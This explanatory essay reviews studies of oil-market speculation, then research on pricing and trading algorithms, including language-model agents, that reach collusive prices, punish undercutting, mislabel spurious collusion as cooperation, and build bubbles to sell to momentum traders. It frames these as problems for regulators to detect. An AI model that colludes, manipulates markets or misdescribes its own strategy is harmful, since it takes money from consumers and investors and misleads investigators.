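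They also used more data, 151 quarterly series from 1972 to 2009, because traders follow far more than four numbers. Their dynamic factor model summarises the series in a few common factors and then separates the shocks with sign restrictions, much as Kilian and Murphy did.

World demand was still the largest cause, explaining up to 43% of the variation in the oil price. Speculative shocks explained up to 14%, and supply shocks less than 8%. Speculation contributed about 15% to the price rise between 2004 and mid-2006, but its contribution levelled off from 2007 to 2008, so even this study found that speculators played little part in the final climb, when public anger at them was greatest.

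Some of the evidence fits the view that investors' money moved the oil price. Speculative shocks became important in 2004, when index investment was growing, and they moved the prices of other commodities in the same direction as oil. Shocks to supply and inventory demand moved those prices in the opposite direction to oil.

A supply disruption can produce the same signs as speculation. If users expect the disruption to get worse, they stock up while production falls and the price rises. Juvenal and Petrella acknowledge this, but argue that such a disruption would have raised the price persistently, whereas the effect they estimated did not last.

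Knittel and Pindyck looked for signs that oil companies had held back production, and found none. The share of drilling rigs in use in the Gulf of Mexico was roughly level from 2004 to 2007 and rose in early 2008. US oil production, which had been falling, was roughly level from 2006 to 2008. These figures are useful evidence about American companies, but they are little evidence about the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members can agree to cut output.

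*Oil Price Spike Exacerbated by Wall Street Speculation?*, a guest post on the economics blog Econbrowser, criticises a 2012 version of Juvenal and Petrella's study and calls their speculative shock a "hybrid". According to the post, that version attributed 58% of the rise in the oil price from 2003 to mid-2008 to demand, 15% to the hybrid shock and 9% to supply disruptions. Those who cited the study as proof that Wall Street drove the price overlooked that demand accounted for almost four times as much of the rise as the hybrid shock.

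*Oil Price Dynamics, Macro-Finance Interactions and the Role of Financial Speculation* uses another model and reaches a very different result. It examines a 65% rise in the real oil price between early 2004 and the third quarter of 2010, and attributes 33 percentage points to "fundamental" financial shocks, 11 to "non fundamental" ones, 5 to the wider economy and 3 to oil supply. It covers a different period from the other studies, but differs from them more in how it divides up the causes.

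### Assumptions that change the answer

The assumed elasticity of supply is the most disputed choice. It affects how much of a price rise is attributed to lost production, even when the price and production data are the same. Suppose that in one month the price rises by 10% and production falls by 0.5%, with a demand elasticity of −0.26 and no change in stocks. If the supply elasticity is 0.025, the higher price should have raised production by 0.25%, so a disruption must have cut production by 0.75%. That cut explains 26% of the price rise. If the supply elasticity is 0.1, the higher price should have raised production by 1%, so the cut must have been 1.5%, which explains 42% of the price rise.

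In *Structural Interpretation of Vector Autoregressions with Incomplete Identification* (2019), Baumeister and Hamilton argued that hard limits of this kind treat an uncertain number as known. They instead used a range of values weighted by plausibility, and found that supply disruptions mattered more than earlier studies had found. Kilian replied in *Understanding the Estimation of Oil Demand and Oil Supply Elasticities* (2022) that the best evidence still puts the one-month supply elasticity close to zero, which makes demand the dominant cause again.

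Good evidence supports Kilian's side for a period as short as a month. Kilian and Murphy cite work by Kellogg, who found that production from Texas oil wells hardly responded to prices. They also report that raising their limit from 0.025 to 0.1 left the estimated effects of the shocks broadly similar. The dispute matters less to the argument about speculators than it may seem, because Baumeister and Hamilton gave inventory building a smaller role than earlier estimates had. Their criticism mostly shifts the explanation from demand to supply.

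The data on oil stocks are a weaker point. Nobody had good monthly figures for the whole world, so Kilian and Murphy took US crude stocks and multiplied them by the ratio of all petroleum stocks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to those in the United States. This leaves out China and oil stored in tankers at sea. Kilian and Murphy reply that China finished its expanded storage facilities only in early 2009, and that widespread speculation should have increased every kind of stock. Knittel and Pindyck used only US figures, which they considered much more reliable.

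Kilian and Lee, in *Quantifying the Speculative Component in the Real Price of Oil*, compared two measures of world oil inventories and found similar results overall. They estimated that speculative demand added between $5 and $14 to the price in mid-2008. That range is wide, but even $14 is a small part of a price above $130.

Researchers also disagree about whether a change in expectations counts as speculation. The same event can therefore appear under different headings:

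| Event | Kilian and Murphy | Knittel and Pindyck | Juvenal and Petrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refiners fill their tanks because they fear a war | Speculative demand | Fundamentals | Inventory demand |
| Producers leave oil underground because they expect a higher price | Supply | Speculation, but checked separately with drilling and production data | Speculation, if stocks above ground also rise |
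| Manufacturers mistake a rise in futures prices for economic growth and buy more oil | Most likely demand for current use | Fundamentals | Speculation, if production falls and stocks rise |

The last row shows the mechanism that Sockin and Xiong (2013) set out in *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets*, by which investors' money could raise the price without creating a surplus. Knittel and Pindyck explicitly treat it as a change in fundamentals. An inventory test cannot rule it out, because the manufacturers use the extra oil. The test can rule out the simpler claim that investors raised the price while everyone else's demand stayed the same.

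### Speculation is not misconduct

The "speculative" share in these studies can include a refiner that stocks up before a war, so it does not measure wrongdoing. Fattouh, Kilian and Mahadeva argue in *The Role of Speculation in Oil Markets* that such purchases are often useful, because the higher price encourages exploration and the stored oil eases the later shortage. They found no workable definition of "excessive" speculation. High profits don't prove that speculation is excessive, because speculators need some reward for taking risks and the ones who lose money rarely attract attention.

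Manipulation leaves more specific traces. In a squeeze, a trader buys futures for more oil than the sellers can deliver that month and then demands delivery. The sellers must bring in oil from distant markets or pay the trader to settle. As Fattouh and colleagues explain, the spot price then rises relative to the price for later delivery, and the price at the delivery point rises relative to prices elsewhere. An investigator can look for these gaps without first working out how much of the overall oil price is explained by fundamentals.

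Collusion can appear in these models as a fundamental. Kilian and Murphy count unexpected output decisions by OPEC as supply shocks, and they find that coordinated cuts helped the oil price recover from 1999 onward. Attributing a price rise to reduced supply doesn't explain why sellers reduced it. In the two-seller market described earlier, a cartel that cuts output from 60 units to 45 would also look like a loss of supply.

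It would also be wrong to treat price movements as misconduct just because a model cannot explain them. Juvenal and Petrella first estimated shocks to supply, world demand and inventory demand. These explained around 85% of the variation in the oil price in four-series models but only around 65% in the larger factor model, so the unexplained share more than doubled although the market was the same. Juvenal and Petrella suspected that some of this share was due to speculation. Rather than assume so, they set out how production, stocks and prices should move if speculation was at work, and then estimated how much of the variation fitted that pattern.

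A regulator studying AI trading agents should not treat the unexplained part of a price movement as proof of collusion. If news and demand explain 65% of the movement, the other 35% may come from missing data, measurement error or causes left out of the analysis. The inventory test, which looks for unsold stock as a sign of an inflated price, will not help much outside markets for storable goods. Nobody consumes shares, so an inflated share price leaves no unsold stock.

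## The view that pricing algorithms collude and that punishment shows it

Researchers who simulate a market can make one seller cut its price and watch how the others react. Oil economists could not run such a test on traders, so they had to infer causes from prices, stocks and traders' positions. In the simulations, software sellers learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. When one undercuts, the other usually cuts its own price for a few periods and then returns to the high price. For Calvano and colleagues, this punishment is what makes a high price collusive.

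### How Q-learning works

The sellers use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as the prices both sellers charged last period, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds the seller's estimate of the total profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less.

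After charging price a in situation s, the seller earns a profit π and arrives in a new situation s′. It then updates a single cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ is again the value today of one unit of next period's profit.

Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Both sellers charged 1.78 last period, and one of them now tries 1.62, a move its table values at 6.20. The cut earns 0.355, while staying at 1.78 would have earned about 0.32. But the seller is now in a situation where it has just undercut its rival, and the best cell in that row is worth only 6.00. The new estimate is

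0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.18.

The estimate falls even though the cut raised profit that day. A Q-learner can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without anyone telling it about retaliation.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, trace the collusion to this foresight. They studied learners that stop charging a price once some other price would have earned more in nearly every past period. These learners may remember past prices, but they will not accept less profit today to earn more later. Nisan and Zerah proved that two such learners, in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, end up within two steps of the non-collusive price on whatever list of prices they choose from.

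### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the 2020 experiment, each unit costs 1 to make and the two products are close but imperfect substitutes. A seller that charges p₁ against a rival's p₂ sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where the 1 stands for customers who buy neither product. The non-collusive price is about 1.47 and the joint-profit price about 1.92. The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between roughly 1.43 and 1.97. Each sees its own profit and the two prices from the previous period, so its table has 225 rows and 15 columns. It knows nothing about demand and cannot communicate.

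The sellers choose prices at random at first, then less often as time passes. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, about one choice in seven was still random after half a million periods. A session ended once both sellers' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration.

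The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations, and 0.85 in the version the researchers examined most closely. To check whether the sellers had failed to learn, the researchers worked out the best strategy against each rival's final behaviour. The sellers fell short of it by 0.2% on average, and in half the sessions both sellers were using the best strategy against each other.

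Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more profit than the coarse price list would produce by itself. When δ was 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 0.16. It rose a little as δ fell further, which the theory of collusion does not predict. The researchers suspect that a low δ also makes the sellers update too fast to learn well.

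Larger groups colluded less, with a profit gain of 0.64 for three sellers and 0.56 for four. Part of this fall comes from slower learning, because a third seller makes each algorithm's table about fifteen times as large. When the researchers allowed three sellers more exploration, the gain rose to nearly 0.75.

The experiment's greatest weakness is that the algorithms learn slowly. At the middle settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Firms could train their software in a simulation beforehand, but most of what a seller learns is specific to its rival. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new rivals, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

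### A forced price cut, period by period

The researchers ran the forced-deviation test after learning had ended. If both sellers had settled at 1.78, a typical test went like this:

- Period 0: both charge 1.78.
- Period 1: the researchers make one seller cut its price, for example to 1.62, which is close to the most profitable price for that period. The other still charges 1.78.
- Period 2: the cheating seller is free to choose again. The other seller drops to about 1.54, a cut of 13%. The cheating seller also goes to a low price, on average just above its rival's, so it seems to have expected the punishment.
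- Periods 3 to 7: both prices climb gradually.
- After that: in most cases both are back where they started.

The demand formula shows why the price cut does not pay. The cheating seller earns about 0.03 extra in period 1. In period 2, with both prices near 1.54, it earns about 0.07 less than it would have at 1.78, and it keeps earning less until prices recover. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the cheating seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

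A price cut in reply is weak evidence by itself, because a seller that isn't trying to punish anyone will also charge less when its rival does. By the same formula, the most profitable one-period reply to a price of 1.62 is about 1.54, which is what the sellers chose. Smaller forced cuts give stronger evidence. If the cheating seller goes only from 1.78 to 1.74, the most profitable reply is about 1.59, yet the other seller still drops to about 1.54. Both sellers then charge less than 1.74. Calvano and colleagues point out that this overshoot is expected from a punishment but not from a system drifting back to its resting point.

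The return to high prices is also part of the evidence for collusion, because the sellers would have had no reason to raise prices again if the forced cut had exposed a profitable opportunity they had overlooked. Sellers that punished forever would not have kept prices high, since random exploration would soon have set off a permanent price war. Across all the combinations of learning rate and exploration, the correlation between the harshness of the punishment and the profit gain was 0.76.

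### Genuine and spurious collusion

In genuine collusion, sellers keep prices high because they have learned that undercutting brings retaliation. Prices can also be high because sellers have not discovered that undercutting would be profitable, which is called spurious collusion. In a 2019 column, Calvano and colleagues explained that the distinction matters for policy because high prices caused by poor learning should fade as AI improves. Better learners would still collude genuinely, and might learn to do so faster.

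The collusion in an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak looks spurious by this standard. Their Q-learners chose quantities and produced less than the non-collusive amount, which raised prices. But they cut output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment cannot have been the reason.

The distinction led to a dispute with Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who studied sellers that learn only from the prices they actually charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that the results depend on whether such sellers explore randomly or mechanically, and that with random exploration they learn genuine collusion. One mechanical method is to fill the table with unrealistically high values at the start. Each price the seller tries then earns less than its value in the table, so the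 seller moves on to another, and it stops exploring once the values have come down. A seller that explores randomly keeps making unexpected price cuts and learns how its rival reacts.

### Language models that set prices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its instructions, its unit cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history, and the plans and insights it had written the period before.

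The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". Another included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Agents given the first version stated this without the reminder in all 20 trials.

Both versions of the instructions, run 21 times each, led to prices above the non-collusive level. The agents told to protect profitability earned close to the joint maximum. Those reminded about undercutting charged 1.69 on average, with a profit gain of about 0.55. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2, using a high level of reasoning. This much more capable model still priced well above the non-collusive level, charging 1.79 on average with a profit gain of about 0.43.

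The agents' written plans suggest one reason. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 were about avoiding one. The reasons in a model's text are not always what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text affected the prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, deleted its insights and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

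The written plans influence prices, though the effect of 0.039 is only about a sixth of the difference between 1.47 and 1.69. A worry that lasts for the whole run may have a larger effect than one sentence in one period.

The evidence of punishment is much weaker for the agents Fish and colleagues studied than for Q-learners. They estimated how each agent's price depended on both prices in the previous period. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, the agents told to protect profitability cut theirs by about 0.01 in the next period, and the others by about 0.002. At that rate, an agent would respond to a cut from 1.78 to 1.62 by cutting its own price by less than 0.02, while a Q-learner cuts its price by 0.24. A rival would gain by undercutting an agent that reacts so little. But the estimate is an average, so it could hide strong reactions to large cuts.

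If these agents weighed today's gain against tomorrow's punishment, telling them that earlier profit is always better than later profit should have made them compete harder. But the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues call all of this collusion because they use the word for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Their evidence for collusion is weaker under the stricter definition, which requires punishment.

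### Four sellers, four different models

Competing firms may well buy pricing software built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such markets with the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee kept their reasoning to a minimum. Each market had four sellers, which received a shortened version of the profitability instructions from the earlier study. They saw the last 20 periods and wrote themselves a short plan and insight.

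With four sellers, the non-collusive price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. Full collusion raises each seller's profit from 0.08 to 0.20, but a seller that cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 periods, and measured the last 50:

| Models running the four sellers | Mean profit gain (Δ) | Mean price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
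|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

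The figure for GPT is negative because prices in 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing. An investigator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for hard competition.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models were present mattered more than whether they were mixed. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for about 30 periods before the two models almost stopped changing them. Because Gemini started and stopped highest, adding it tended to leave the market at a higher price. DeepSeek kept undercutting during the early price decline, which led Claude to lower its prices too.

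These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for any single pairing is weak. None of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest case is the market with all four models, which was significantly less collusive on a second test and gave almost the same result in two separate batches of runs.

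The CMA cites research by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of agents were less likely to collude. Lee's results support the finding on variety only when all four models compete, and they can't show whether group size matters, because every market had four sellers. With four sellers, however, Claude and Gemini reached higher profit gains than the Q-learners' 0.56.

The CMA also suggests that firms consider adding explicit anti-collusion rules to a model's instructions. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tried this with pairs of language models that chose quantities and found no reliable improvement. Penalties imposed from outside did reduce severe collusion, from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

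In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that kept the price up did not gain the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's lower price gave it a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would have found DeepSeek, which had followed Gemini's high price while charging slightly less.

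DeepSeek could keep this advantage because Gemini seldom retaliated. Lee recorded every time a rival newly moved at least a cent below a seller, and whether that seller cut its price in the next period:

| Model | Share of undercuts answered with a cut, periods 2–30 | Periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% |

Gemini and Claude may have learned from early retaliation to leave prices alone, which would make later punishment unnecessary, or they may just have stopped reacting. In four of the Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the non-collusive profit. A seller that alone cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much, but the agents described the arrangement as stable and cooperative and said none of them could gain by leaving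 it. This was spurious collusion, but an investigator who relied on the agents' written explanations would have called it genuine.

### Running the test on real sellers

Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could demand a suspect's pricing algorithm and test it in a close copy of its market. The result with new partners shows that one seller's algorithm would not be enough, so a regulator would need the software of every important seller, copied at the same moment with its memory intact. A Q-learner's memory is its Q-table and the latest prices, while a language model's is its instructions, the market history and any notes it has written to itself.

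The regulator would also need the exact version of each model. Lee collected data on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a provider had changed a model in between. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the regulator should restart the market many times from the same point, with and without the forced cut, and compare the average prices. Fish and colleagues' rewound runs show that this is practical.

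To tell punishment from an ordinary reply, the regulator must know roughly which reply would be most profitable in a single period, and that depends on costs and demand. Errors in estimating either could make a competitive reply look like punishment. Testing price cuts of several sizes would help, because overshooting after a small price cut is hard to explain as ordinary competition. The test should continue long enough to see whether prices recover.

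A test in the live market avoids the need to copy that market, but a court or regulator would have to order the price cut, and demand or costs may change during the test. Rivals' software may also react differently if a price cut could reflect lower costs, a case that Calvano and colleagues did not study.

A price cut unrelated to current costs or demand could sometimes replace the forced cut. It can come from a typing error, a failed data feed or a promotion that head office scheduled months earlier. Random exploration can also produce a usable cut if the seller's logs record which prices were exploratory. Such a cut is most useful if rivals could see the price but not the reason for it, and if the seller soon returned to its usual pricing.

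The undercuts that Lee counted are a weaker substitute because a seller may have cut its price in response to something its rivals had just done. They are also rare in the markets that matter most. After period 30, Claude sellers faced a new undercut in only about one period in 160, so an investigator might need a long price history to find enough cases.

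## How trading agents reach collusive profits in simulations

Dou and colleagues simulated a securities market in which Q-learning agents could not see one another's orders. The agents still learned to restrain their trading. In some conditions they punished each other for trading too aggressively, and in others they earned about as much without reacting to each other at all.

### The simulated market

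The simulation extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. As Aldridge (2026) describes it in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, an informed trader hides orders among those of noise traders, and a market maker sets the price from the total. The market maker, a firm ready to take the other side of others' trades, cannot tell who sent which order, but heavy buying suggests that somebody has good news.

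Dou and colleagues repeat this market many times, with a new asset each period. The asset expires at the end of the period, like an option or future close to maturity. There are four kinds of participant:

- Informed speculators, such as hedge funds, know the value v that the asset will have when it expires. Each chooses an order x.
- Noise traders buy or sell a random amount u, with a standard deviation of σᵤ.
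- Information-insensitive investors ignore news. They buy when the price p is below the asset's average value v̄ and sell when it is above, and their total order is z = −ξ(p − v̄). Dou and colleagues have in mind retail investors who follow chart patterns, and pension funds that hedge short-term risks.
- The market maker sees y, the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, and chooses the price that minimises the expected value of (y + z)² + θ(p − v)². The first term is the cost of being left with a large position, and the second is the cost of a price far from the asset's value.

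The number ξ measures the size of the insensitive investors' presence. When ξ is high, they absorb most of the orders and the price is close to v̄ + y/ξ. When ξ is near zero, the price is the market maker's best estimate of the asset's value, as in Kyle's model.

In the main experiments ξ is 500, so each unit that somebody buys raises the price by about 1/500, or 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average and two speculators buy x₁ and x₂. On average, the first earns

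[1 − 0.002 × (x₁ + x₂)] × x₁.

This has the same form as the profit in the two-seller market described earlier, with orders in place of output. In the non-collusive benchmark, each speculator buys about 167 units and earns 55.6. In a cartel, each would buy 125 and earn 62.5.

The agents' average profit gain Δ was about 0.75 when noise trading was light, and their profits were about 10% above the non-collusive benchmark. To reach that Δ, each speculator needs to buy about 146 units instead of 167. The price then moves 58% of the way from the average to the asset's true value, compared with 67% without collusion. An investigator who did not know the true value would have little chance of noticing the difference.

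Each agent received the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price as inputs, but not the other agents' orders. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, its Q-table had 3,100 rows and 15 columns. The market maker also learned, by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and a run ended only when no agent's preferred orders had changed for a million periods.

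### Punishment through the price

With σᵤ at 0.1, noise traders hardly affect the price, so the last price shows almost exactly how much the speculators bought or sold. This makes a price-trigger strategy possible. Green and Porter described such strategies for ordinary cartels in 1984, and Dou and colleagues adapt them to trading.

When the asset is worth more than average, the speculators buy cautiously. If the price exceeds what they expected by more than ω × λ × σᵤ, where λ is the effect of one unit's purchase on the price, they suspect that somebody bought too much. With probability η, they switch to the non-collusive order in the next period and may keep using it for up to T periods. The same rule applies to selling when the asset is worth less than average. A burst of noise trading can also push the price past the threshold, so the speculators sometimes punish when nobody has cheated.

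To test whether the agents had learned something like this, the researchers let them finish learning and then added an unexpected noise order, which moved the price against them as it would have if one of them had cheated.

| Size of the shock, as a share of a speculator's average order | Average response in the next period |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | None |
| 2.5% | Both agents trade more aggressively |
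| 11.5% | About as aggressive as after the 2.5% shock |
| 15% | About as aggressive as after the 2.5% shock |

The simulated agents ignored the smallest price shock and responded about equally to the others, as a trigger rule predicts. An agent that was simply adjusting to the price would have responded more to a larger shock. After the 2.5% shock, the simulated agents' reaction moved the price further than the shock itself had, and they were still trading somewhat more aggressively than usual one period later.

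Dou and colleagues also ran a forced-deviation test, in which they made one agent trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent earned more and the other lost. In the next period, both agents traded equally aggressively and earned less than usual, so the deviating agent took part in its own punishment.

The most convincing evidence is that Δ fell to zero when the last price was hidden from the agents, which left them unable to detect aggressive trading.

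The punishment is clear in the averages but small. When Δ is 0.75, speculators who return fully to the non-collusive benchmark raise their orders by about 14%. In the version of the theory that Dou and colleagues matched to the simulation, η = 0.327, so speculators punish about a third of the time and the average rise is around 5%. The researchers could detect this rise because they averaged 10,000 simulated paths in each of 1,000 runs. An investigator with the trading history of one real market would have far less data to average.

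None of the agents had any concept of punishment. Dou and colleagues explain how they arrived at it:

1. At first the agents choose orders at random. Against a rival that is also acting randomly, aggressive orders earn more on average, so the agents come to prefer them in every situation.
2. As random choices become rare, both agents trade aggressively and push the price far from its average. They learn that a period following such an extreme price is worth little, because both keep trading hard.
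3. After a moderate price, the agents still prefer an aggressive order. But it leads to an extreme price, and so to a poor next period, which lowers the order's value in the Q-table. Eventually it falls below the value of a cautious order, and the agents switch. Profits then rise, which reinforces the switch.

After an extreme price, the agents still prefer the aggressive order, so the punishment is left over from the intense competition in which they began.

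This kind of collusion depends on noise trading varying very little. At ξ = 500, it dominated up to a noise level (σᵤ) of about 2.7, roughly 1% of the variation in the speculators' combined orders. In Kyle's original model, by comparison, noise trading varies exactly as much as the informed trader's orders.

Price-trigger collusion between fully rational speculators is impossible under heavy noise. Dou and colleagues proved that it is also impossible when there are few insensitive investors, even if noise is low. With few such investors, the market maker tries hard to work out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators must then keep their orders small relative to the noise, however little there is, to keep their information from leaking into the price. As a result, the price never shows clearly whether one of them has cheated.

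### Profits from unlucky losses

The agents still earned collusive profits in those conditions because of over-pruning bias, a learning error in which an algorithm permanently stops placing aggressive orders after unlucky losses.

Suppose σᵤ is 100, the asset is again worth 1 more than average, and the other speculator buys 125 units. An agent earns 69.4 on average if it buys 167 units and 62.5 if it buys 125, so the aggressive order is better. But if noise traders buy 120 units in the same period, they raise the price by 0.24, and the aggressive order earns only 29.4.

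With a learning rate α of 0.1, and leaving future profits aside, two such periods in a row lower the aggressive order's value in the table from 69.4 to 65.4 and then to 61.8. This is below the cautious order's value of 62.5, so the agent switches to the cautious order. Once it has stopped experimenting, it never tries the aggressive order again, so it never corrects the estimate of 61.8, which is too low.

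Good luck has no such lasting effect, because an agent that overrates an order keeps using it, and later results correct the mistake. This asymmetry works most against large orders, whose profits vary more with the noise. Dou and colleagues compare the result to risk aversion, although the agents' only goal is profit. They call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and price-trigger collusion "artificial intelligence".

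A smaller α makes the error rarer because each result counts for less. At 0.001, the same two periods would lower the aggressive order's value by less than 0.1. Dou and colleagues paired agents with different learning rates in the high-noise market, with these profit gains for the first agent:

| | Rival's α is 0.1 | Rival's α is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's α is 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| First agent's α is 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

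An agent earns more with the slower, more accurate learner, whichever learner its rival uses. But when both agents use it, Δ is only 0.2, compared with 0.8 when both use the faster, less accurate one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent's best choice leaves both worse off.

When Dou and colleagues let the agents learn which learning rate (α) to use, the agents settled on high values together and kept their profits, so competition did not drive out the careless learners. Real trading firms are less likely to do the same by accident, because their engineers usually choose the learning rate, and a firm that tried a slower learner against its rivals would discover the extra profit.

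### What a punishment test would find

In the high-noise market, the agents did not respond to an unexpected noise order. When the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively for a period, it earned more at the other's expense. The other agent kept trading as before, and the first returned to its previous order as soon as it was free to choose. Agents in markets with few insensitive investors behaved the same way, whether noise was high or low.

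An investigator who relied on the forced-deviation test would catch the first kind of collusion and clear the second, although Δ is high in both. The two kinds also respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Price-trigger strategies | Over-pruning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Little noise and many insensitive investors | Heavy noise or few insensitive investors |
| After a forced aggressive trade | Both agents trade harder, then return | No reaction |
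| More noise trading | Δ falls | Δ rises |
| Agents that value future profit more | Δ rises | Little change |
| More speculators, from two to nine | Δ falls once there are four or more | Δ rises in the simulation |

Together, the effects of noise give a U-shaped curve, with Δ lowest at intermediate noise levels. If a real market became noisier for outside reasons and speculators' profit gain grew, punishment would be an unlikely explanation. An investigator would need to recalculate both benchmarks at each noise level, because noise can also change the non-collusive profit.

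The table's last row is less reliable. Dou and colleagues write that their theory agrees with the result that Δ rises with more speculators, but their proposition predicts that Δ falls under both mechanisms.

Over-pruning counts as collusion under Dou and colleagues' broad definition but is spurious by Calvano and colleagues' standard. The broad definition requires only that profits exceed the non-collusive benchmark and that an agent could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by deviating.

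### Who loses

With ξ at 500, each of the two speculators earned an average of about 54 under either mechanism. The other side of the market changed with the noise:

| σᵤ | Two speculators together | Insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +108 | −108 | About 0 |
| 100 | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +109 | +16 | −125 |

At a σᵤ of 100, where over-pruning already dominates, insensitive investors bear more than four-fifths of the losses. Noise traders bear most of them in the last row, and also in a market with few insensitive investors, where they lost about 0.8 of the roughly 1.08 that the speculators gained. Dou and colleagues write in their introduction that the profits from over-pruning come mainly from noise traders, which is true in those two cases but not at a σᵤ of 100.

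When insensitive investors are numerous, noise traders lose the same amount whether or not the speculators collude. Noise traders raise the price when they buy and lower it when they sell, which costs them λσᵤ² per period on average, and this formula does not depend on the speculators' behaviour. With λ at 0.002, the loss is 20 when σᵤ is 100 and 125 when it is 250, as in the table.

The extra profit from collusion comes from the insensitive investors. Without collusion, the two speculators would have earned about 98 together instead of 108, and the insensitive investors would have been about 10 better off at every noise level. A regulator that identified victims by who lost the most would blame collusion for losses that noise traders would have suffered anyway.

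Collusion also affects other people, because prices carry less information and the market becomes less liquid, so an order of a given size costs more to carry out.

### From holding back to building bubbles

The agents described so far learn only from what has already happened. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) calls this reactive Q-learning and contrasts it with planning, in which an algorithm also anticipates how its trades will change later conditions. In a second project, Dou, Goldstein and Ji placed planning agents in a market with momentum traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

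Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 105. Competing speculators would push the price towards 105. The planning agents learn to keep buying together until the price is well above 105, perhaps 110. Momentum traders see the rise and buy as well. The agents sell to them near the top, and the price falls back to 105. After bad news they can do the reverse.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two reasons why collusion around a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. And if a bubble fails to form, the others can do little to punish whoever spoiled it. The agents overcame both problems without communicating, but only when momentum trading was strong. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger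 rules, a more complex variant of the strategy in the quiet market.

Agents that build a bubble go from collusion to manipulation, because they profit by moving the price away from the asset's value. Their trading makes the price respond too much to news and then reverse, whereas speculators who hold back make it respond too little. An investigator who screened only for sluggish prices would miss the bubbles.

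Momentum traders can cause an overshoot by themselves, so it does not prove manipulation. The order logs described earlier would be better evidence. An agent that buys at 108 when it forecasts the asset's value at 105 is not trading on its forecast alone, but it may only be following a trend that others started.

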